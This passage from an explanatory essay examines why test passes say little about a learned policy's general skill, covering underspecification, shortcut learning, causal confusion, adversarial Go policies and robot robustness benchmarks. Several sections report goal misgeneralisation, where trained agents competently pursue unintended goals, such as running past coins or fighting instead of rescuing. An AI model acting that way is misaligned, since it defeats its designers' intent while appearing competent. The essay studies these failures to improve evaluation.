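| Cannot yet drive | 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |

A pass practically rules out the possibility that the candidate can't drive, whether the candidate is a person or a network. Almost any person who can drive around a town for 40 minutes has the general skill, so a pass is strong evidence that a person has it. A network could pass with or without the general skill, and the test barely distinguishes between the two cases.

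More passes of the same kind would help only slowly, because each one multiplies the odds in favour of the general skill by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Raising the probability that the network has the general skill from 0.50 to 0.98 would take 72 consecutive independent passes, and even a policy with that skill would manage this only about 2.5% of the time. A different kind of test works much better. If a policy with the general skill passes a snowy route with probability 0.95 and one with the substitute passes with probability 0.10, a single pass on that route raises 0.50 to about 0.90. To choose that test, the evaluator has to know or guess that the substitute fails in snow.

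The figure of 0.50 is an assumption. Engineers who know how they trained the network might argue for 0.2 or 0.9 instead, and after an ordinary pass their estimate would be about 0.21 or 0.90, respectively.

### What people infer from a language model's answers

People often judge a machine as if they had experience of its kind. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with language models. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will succeed on another.

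Their survey asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again. It collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate. When they did change it, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism.

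The researchers then used those predictions to check how well people's expectations would match the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, scoring 0.569 out of 1, but worst for a user who wanted 99% confidence. The second result is less certain, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that level and the estimates came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and people may have since learned what to expect.

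The study's mathematical point doesn't depend on those scores. A more capable model can do worse in use if its successes lead people to misjudge what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. The same user may assume that the second model can do single-variable calculus because it can do multivariable calculus, which is harder. If the user then gives it equal amounts of all three, it will get a third of the work wrong.

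Two experiments suggest why people make this mistake. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. In the example above, they would start with something like 0.98 for the network too.

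### Giving human exams to language models

Researchers regularly give language models exams written for people, and can therefore check whether a pass means the same thing for both. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that such exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the error.

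Let F be the set of interpretations of a concept that people actually hold, and let f* be the correct one. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that f* is the only interpretation in F to get entirely right. If people hold only three wrong interpretations, at most three well-chosen questions will rule them all out. Without the restriction to F, a short exam proves very little, because there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about a concept, and three correct answers still leave 131,072 of them possible.

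The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But for concepts they had defined correctly, the models still misclassified about 28% of examples (guessing would misclassify 50%), and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. Requiring the models to classify some examples correctly as well as give a definition made their later answers only slightly more reliable.

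The models failed at high rates after defining a concept correctly, but the evidence for the comparison with people is weaker. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make, rather than with people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as spotting a psychological bias in an online forum post, may be hard for people too. The models were current in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

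Another way to compare people and models is to see whether they find the same questions hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions whose difficulty had been measured with real students. On 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.13. On mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, it was 0.39. *RIDE* (2025) found a somewhat closer match on another set of mathematics problems, where the models' accuracy tended to fall as the difficulty assigned by people rose (rank correlation -0.52).

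Part of the mismatch on the medical exam arises because the questions were too easy for the models. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest, which leaves little variation in difficulty for models to correlate with difficulty for students. Li and colleagues also looked for questions that were easy for students but that most models failed, and found that these made up at most 1.3% of the easy questions in any of the four exams. So the exams don't show models commonly failing where students succeed, although a single model could still have odd failures that the others don't share. It remains uncertain whether a model with a high exam score also has the other qualities we expect of a student with that score.

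Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing scores between groups, called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues apply it to AI in *Position*, which argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. If X is a test score, ξ the underlying ability and g the group, the condition is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of scores. Two test-takers of equal ability must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. If this fails between people and networks, the same mark may stand for different abilities.

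A test that works well on thousands of people can measure something quite different in a model. The clearest evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. These often include the same question in opposite forms, so that a person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 language models and 29 such questionnaires. People's average scores on the two forms had correlations of -0.69 to -0.82, while models' had correlations of +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses and 9% to 16% in people's. Exams have right answers, so a tendency to agree probably distorts them less.

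### Testing a network more thoroughly than a person

Evaluators do not, however, have to limit a network's test to 40 minutes. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, an essay that is mostly pessimistic about such tests, lists several advantages that evaluators have with AI. They can run a system many times without it remembering earlier runs, control what information it receives and inspect its internal workings. An examiner can do none of this with a learner. A borderline learner may pass or fail by luck, but evaluators can have a network drive a route a thousand times, which largely removes luck from the result.

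Evaluators can also test a network in situations that would be too dangerous for a learner. In a simulator, they can make a child run out from behind a van at any distance, or make the brakes fail on a hill. These situations are often the most likely to show whether the network has the general skill or a narrow substitute. With enough effort, evaluators can learn far more about how a network drives than any examiner knows about a learner.

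They still learn it only for the situations they try. In the Bayes example, a thousand ordinary drives would distinguish the two kinds of candidate, because about 950 passes would point to the general skill and about 900 to the substitute. But this works only because the example fixes those rates in advance. Outside the example, a narrow substitute may pass ordinary drives as often as the general skill.

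The same essay points out that short tests of people have limits too. Employers guard against theft with audits, divided responsibilities and cameras rather than relying on a test to find out who will steal. Short tests therefore tell us more about people than about learned policies mainly when they measure skill.

A more ambitious reply is to build up a track record for similar networks. If many networks of one kind had passed a test and then driven safely for years, our estimate for the next network of that kind would no longer start at 0.50. Engineers already reason this way about other software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions the past failures of similar software as one form of evidence for a Bayesian assessment.

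Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier calculations of the test miles needed had ignored anything known before the test. They developed a way to include such knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 (an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). The method then assumes, of all the full distributions that fit this belief, the one least favourable to the vehicle.

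In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than some larger rate p. After n drives without a failure, the least favourable distribution gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assessor is 90% confident that a policy fails on at most 1 in 10,000 drives, and wants 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. About 830 clean drives are then enough, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three, though the hard part is justifying the 90%. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the requirement rises to about 3,270, so a weak prior belief saves no testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

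### Copies and updates

A thousand robotaxis may all run the same network, whereas a thousand licensed drivers are all different people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a driver, human or network, misreads a certain layout of temporary traffic lights. The expected number of drivers who misread it is ten in either group, and among the people the actual number will be about that. Among a thousand copies of one network, there is a 99% chance that none will misread it and a 1% chance that all of them will, in which case they could all fail at the same roadworks on the same morning.

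*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the general argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that when many institutions use the same model, they lose the protection of having different decision-makers. Copying also has an advantage. When engineers find and repair a fault in one car, the next update removes it from all of them, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Copies also add less evidence than their number suggests. If copies of one network complete a million drives without incident, we learn a lot about how that network performs on those roads. But this doesn't show how networks of its kind usually perform, because all the copies count as one example.

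Networks from different developers would supply more test-takers, but perhaps not many more. If k networks have outcomes with an average correlation of ρ between any two, then together they give as much information about the whole group as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 networks are worth about three, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The true correlation for driving networks is an open question. Language models from different providers do choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would produce, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), so counting providers can overstate how different the models are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that the amount of excess agreement depends on what the researcher treats as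 independent, and on which models and questions the comparison includes.

Updates make it harder to build up a track record for a learned policy. People change from year to year, but mostly in familiar ways, such as gaining experience or losing eyesight. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations that the engineers never meant to affect. Suppose the engineers are 98% confident that one version has no serious fault, and each update has a 5% chance of adding one that nobody notices. Without new tests, their confidence should fall to about 93% after one update and about 59% after ten.

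This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because most updates are meant to improve the system and many will remove faults. Zhao and colleagues studied how often human drivers took over during 51 months of public road tests by Waymo, a developer of driverless cars. Waymo updated its software during that period, so they used models in which reliability changes over time. Such models can show whether successive versions are improving, but repeating the 40-minute test would add very little evidence that the latest update did no harm.

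## Why can policies with the same test score behave differently after deployment?

Suppose the taxi company's engineers train their network twice, using the same code and the same recordings of human drivers. Both versions pass the 40-minute test with the same score, but in the first winter one drives adequately in snow and the other keeps drifting out of its lane. Training could produce either version because many ways of steering fit recordings from a flat, dry city equally well. The test didn't reveal the difference because it included no snow.

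Researchers have found several ways that policies with the same test score can come to behave differently after deployment. Most of the original experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small or now outdated networks, but researchers were still finding and trying to fix the same problems in 2025 and 2026.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

A network starts training with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and usually receives its examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order. Engineers often pay little attention to the seed, because networks trained with different seeds tend to score about the same on a held-out test, which uses examples excluded from training.

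A toy model of lane-keeping shows why the seed can still matter. Suppose a network steers by combining two cues, the lane markings and the kerb:

steering = a × (angle suggested by markings) + b × (angle suggested by kerb).

In the dry city, both cues always give the correct angle, so the network steers perfectly whenever a + b = 1. Training adjusts a and b to reduce the steering error. Because the cues are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random initial value. One seed might end with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both networks get a perfect score. When snow hides the markings and the first cue drops to zero, the first network turns the wheel a tenth as far as it should, and the second turns it nine-tenths as far.

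D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 should be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones.

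Pixelated photographs are harder, so a lower average score is expected. But the 50 copies lost different amounts, and difficulty alone should have lowered all their scores about equally. The ordinary scores also did not reliably predict which copies would handle pixelation best.

The same researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the final training stage. The networks differed more from one another on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from the four familiar types. For example, two of them gave similarly trustworthy probabilities for the familiar types but not for the new one. A clinic that replaced its camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on the random start used in training.

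*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found an even clearer contrast in speech recognition. It compared six versions of a model that differed only in seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. A larger model showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points. That comparison used only three seeds, which tend to give a narrower range than six.

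This variation also makes it harder to show that one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that, in medical imaging, two copies of the same model can differ significantly because of their seeds. Researchers therefore need stronger evidence before they attribute a difference between two models to their designs. For the same reason, if the taxi company tests one network in snow and then deploys another from the same training procedure, the test result may not hold for the network in the cars.

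### Cues that work until conditions change

Comparing policies trained with different random seeds won't reveal a problem they all share. For example, nearly every training run can learn to rely on a strong shortcut, a cue that works in training and testing but isn't what the task is about.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the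 moons were smaller. An ordinary held-out test can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

The lane-keeping model shows why training favours such cues. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error, then changes each weight in proportion. Suppose the signal from the lane markings is three times as strong as the signal from the kerb. If both weights start at zero, the weight on the markings grows three times as fast, and each unit of it has three times the effect on the steering, so the markings end up supplying nine-tenths of the steering. Training then stops because the error on the recordings is zero, even though relying on the kerb would have worked both on the recordings and in snow.

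Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal marker in the image, and to use the rate of pneumonia at that hospital in its predictions. More X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't necessarily have helped, because they would have contained the same markers.

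Engineers can sometimes rule out a shortcut by design. A convolutional network, which applies the same processing to every part of an image, couldn't have used position to tell stars from moons. But engineers need to know about a shortcut before they can design against it.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Some shortcuts rely on consequences of the actions that a policy is supposed to learn. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each recorded image. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which reverses cause and effect.

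Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. On these recordings, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for the first image of each braking episode, before the light appears, and for the first image after it, when the driver has just let go but the light is still on. It is right for the other 598 of the 600 images in each minute, or 99.7% of the time. But if the network drives the car by this rule, it will never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

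Removing the dashboard from the images fixes this case, but other inputs also reveal what the driver just did. De Haan and colleagues report results by Wang and colleagues, who compared two networks driving in a realistic video game. One network received only the current view, while the other also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out human actions | 0.834 | 0.989 |
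| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Choosing between the two policies by the held-out test would have meant picking the one that drove worse. The collision figures alone would be weak evidence of this because they varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the first average and 2.55 around the second, but that policy also did worse on the other driving measures. Small mistakes could also build up as each policy drove.

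*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) give a more general explanation. Both treat the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The correlation between the light and the braking is real, but it comes from the hazard.

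To address this confusion, De Haan and colleagues first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs represents a different guess about what the driver was responding to. The researchers then either let the network drive with various subsets or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, and keep the guess that works best. This can succeed where the held-out test fails because it uses information that wasn't in the recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human demonstrators were looking, and reports that this reduces the confusion. Gaze data presumably helps less when people often look at the misleading cue.

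### Doing the wrong thing well

A policy can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The policy then doesn't copy a human's actions, but the reward can still fail to distinguish what the designers want from something that usually accompanies it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the policy can't rely on memorising them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the policy was rewarded only for touching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The character still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

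One reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. For example, if reaching the coin and going right earn the same reward in every training level of a game, a policy meant to reach the coin may learn to go right instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the term doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or want anything.

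Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar policy and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%. The small advantage could easily come from avoiding obstacles rather than looking for coins. The trained policy sometimes kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

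Even "go right" was only one of several possible descriptions of what the policy had learned. It might have learned to go to the wall that the coin was normally next to. Langosco and colleagues checked by making the wall passable, and the character went through it all 114 times it got that far. They could tell these two goals apart only because they thought of a level where the goals would lead to different behaviour.

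A policy that competently does the wrong thing can be worse than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues studied a policy that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the policy followed it and did far worse than random movement would have, even though its falling reward was one of its inputs. When they instead turned the policy's view upside down, it merely got stuck.

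Goal misgeneralisation can also appear because a policy runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues trained a policy in a game where it collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step games, the policy often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. A test of 25-step games would have missed this. The researchers designed many of their examples to fail in this way, so the examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how common it is.

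Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show mathematically why such levels may not be enough if they are much rarer. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop. If scores range from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can score at most α below the best possible average. So if α is no larger than ε, that policy can count as fully trained.

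Suppose the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000. Running past it every time lowers the average score by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may not remove this behaviour.

Their proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's score. If a policy keeps running past moved coins, its regret is high in those levels, so training selects more of them. In the idealised version, a policy trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret scores within ε of the best in any mix of the available levels. This requires the relevant levels to be available in training and their rewards to be correct. In their experiments, policies trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than policies trained on a fixed random mix of levels, but they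 still sometimes misgeneralised.

### When a fully visible task is partly hidden

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning can also generalize poorly when new settings come from the same distribution as the training settings. If training covers only a few settings, the best policy for those settings may perform poorly in a new one.

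Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of two rooms, and a hand-drawn plan in the hall shows which one. If the robot opens the wrong door, it loses a point, returns to the hall and tries again, up to 50 times. The task is fully observed because the plan always contains the answer. The robot learned to read every plan correctly in the training buildings, but in new buildings, where the handwriting varies, it reads the plan correctly only 80% of the time.

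The robot's training is therefore compatible with two possible buildings, one with the parcel in the room the plan seems to show (probability 0.8) and one with it in the other room (probability 0.2). The robot can't tell which building it is in from what it sees in the hall. The parcel's location is partly hidden from this robot, even though a better reader could find it on the plan.

| Policy | Wrong doors in a training building | Average wrong doors in a new building |
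|---|---|---|
| Always open the door that the plan seems to show | 0 | 10 |
| If the plan is unclear, choose at random each time, favouring that door 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open that door first, then the other if it was wrong | 0 | 0.2 |

All three policies are perfect in training. In a new building, the first usually opens the right door at once, but when it is wrong it opens the same door 50 times, because the plan looks the same on every visit to the hall. It therefore averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 wrong openings. The second policy is the best that a robot without memory can do. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in tasks of this kind, such a policy should choose each option in proportion to the square root of its probability. Since √0.8 is twice √0.2, it should choose the likelier door twice as often as the other. The third policy does much better than the first by remembering one mistake.

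The general formula averages in the same way over every environment that fits the training data:

expected score of π = Σ P(M | D) × (score of π in M),

where π is the policy, M is a possible environment and D is what training revealed. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which some relevant facts are hidden. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the training levels as fully observed. In such a task, a best policy needs neither memory nor chance, so the training has no reason to produce the second or third policy.

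This behaviour appeared in an experiment where a policy had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard training method produced a policy that repeated its wrong guesses indefinitely. Two modified policies, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that eliminated wrong answers, matched the standard policy on the training pictures and did better on new ones.

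A training method called LEEP was tested on four video games, with 200 training levels each. LEEP trains four policies on different random selections of the levels and penalises each for departing too far from a combination of all four. In levels where the policies disagree, the combined policy may choose any of several actions. On new levels, LEEP did better than standard training in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard policy got worse on new mazes as training continued and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started from.

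LEEP uses only a rough approximation to the full problem, and the regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied in 2025 can't remove the uncertainty either. Their main guarantee assumes that the policy can tell which level it is in. When it can't, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid. In the example with two rooms, any first choice of door is wrong in one of the two possible buildings. A robot that picks its first door by tossing a coin chooses wrongly half the time in either building, and no policy can do better than that in both buildings.

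### What broader training fixes

These problems all arise because too many policies fit the training data, so training on more varied data should help by ruling some of them out. CoinRun provides good evidence for this. When Shah and colleagues trained a policy with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to reach coins throughout the level, including in places where it had never found one. In the game with monsters, training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 exposed the policy to periods without monsters, and it then behaved almost exactly like a policy trained on 200-step episodes.

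Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained a policy to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in a region around the top right corner. As they enlarged the region, the policy became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Engineers may therefore vary the right feature during training but over too narrow a range.

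Another approach is to pretrain a network on a broad collection of data before training it for a specific task. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 versions of BiT, an image network pretrained this way, alongside the 50 copies of ResNet-50. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
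| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on every altered test, and was five times as accurate on photographs with altered contrast. Some of this improvement may come from BiT's larger size, since the comparison changed both the network and its training. A broadly trained driving network would probably also have fewer strange failures than one trained only in one dry city.

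However, BiT's results still depended on the seed. The spread between copies was smaller for pixelated photographs but larger for altered contrast and for objects in varied settings. Two copies of BiT disagreed on about 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of those showing objects in varied settings, although all copies started from the same pretrained network. The retina networks were also pretrained, and they still diverged on images from the new camera. Pretraining can therefore raise average performance in unfamiliar conditions without making every copy behave alike.

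Engineers also have to anticipate which variations will matter. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing, and that a policy may come to depend on any of them. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. The assistant keeps booking restaurant tables during the pandemic, when she would rather meet by video. The taxi company could add snow to its recordings because it knows its new city has snowy winters. But if every recording came from a city without trams, adding snow would not teach the network how to behave around trams.

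## Do learned policies fail where people would not?

A network that drives worse in snow is failing where people do too. The more worrying failures come from changes that people barely notice or that make the task easier for them, because a tester who relies on a human sense of difficulty wouldn't think to try those changes. The best way to find such failures is to have people and policies learn the same task, then change it in the same way for both.

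### Easier versions of Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, compared learned policies with people on altered Atari video games. They altered the games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory, mostly to make them simpler. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still.

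The policies came from six standard reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO and IMPALA. Each policy had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. The people were volunteers recruited online, each assigned to one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to get a baseline score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis included 128, an average of about 8.5 per game.

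People scored higher on average in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. Their average scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, which gained police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a different maze. Most policies lost most of their advantage over random play. Even IMPALA, one of the more robust methods, lost more than half of its advantage in ten games. The table shows average scores before and after six of the changes.

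| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | -15.2 → -12.2 | 18 → -15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | -2.8 → -0.9 | 99 → -1 | 94 → -3 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels to the right | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
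| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Because games use different scales, the researchers measured each change relative to random play:

change = (A′ − A) / |A|,

where A is how far a player's score exceeds that of random button-pressing in the original game, and A′ is the same quantity in the altered one. A result of −100% means that the player has become no better than random. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 244 in the original maze and 202 in the new one. People's advantage therefore fell from 753 points to 472, a change of −37%. PPO's fell from 6,981 to 155, or −98%.

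The failures in Pong and Kangaroo have plausible explanations. In Pong, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, and earlier research found that some policies used the opponent's position to work out where the ball was. Policies that do this lose their shortcut when the opponent stands still. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but also scores points by punching monkeys. The policies seem to have learned to fight instead of rescue, an example of goal misgeneralisation, so they scored almost nothing when there were no monkeys to fight.

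Some policies in the study received a description of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw image. Colour changes hardly affected these policies. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of its advantage in nine of the 15 games. But changes to how a game worked still caused large losses for all the object-based policies.

The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose versions on which most policies did badly and people were likely to do well. People also always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for people's scores before and after the change are fully separate in only six games. These limitations don't explain why the policies got so much worse at games that had become easier.

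### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Failures like these can persist even when a policy becomes very good at its task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it didn't play Go well in the ordinary sense.

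Its strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. He said that a human opponent would spot the danger quite easily.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Later defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries could still beat the defended programs.

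People may have blind spots like KataGo's, but no one has been able to search for them as thoroughly. An adversary can play a fixed copy of KataGo as many times as it needs to, whereas a human champion would learn from the losses over millions of games. Still, an amateur can reliably exploit KataGo's blind spot, which remained after an enormous number of training games.

### Robot policies when something moves

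Much of the evidence about robots comes from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it mainly to test vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. By 2025, several of these models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argued that the standard test is too similar to the training. It uses the same instructions, visual surroundings, objects and rules for success. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to see.

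When the researchers moved objects further, two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to reach for the place where the object had been in training. In one demonstration, the researchers removed the salad dressing, and the gripper closed on empty air. In another, they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm still picked up the dressing.

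*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month, tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The average losses here are calculated from its results.

| Change | Average loss, ten models (percentage points) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% on standard tasks) | π0 (94.2% on standard tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
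| Noise in the images | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of objects | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

According to the study's summary, performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Several models did fall that far when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed, but other results were much better. OpenVLA-OFT lost fewer than five points when the background changed. Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist also performed better when the viewpoint changed, presumably because the wrist camera's view of the object changed less.

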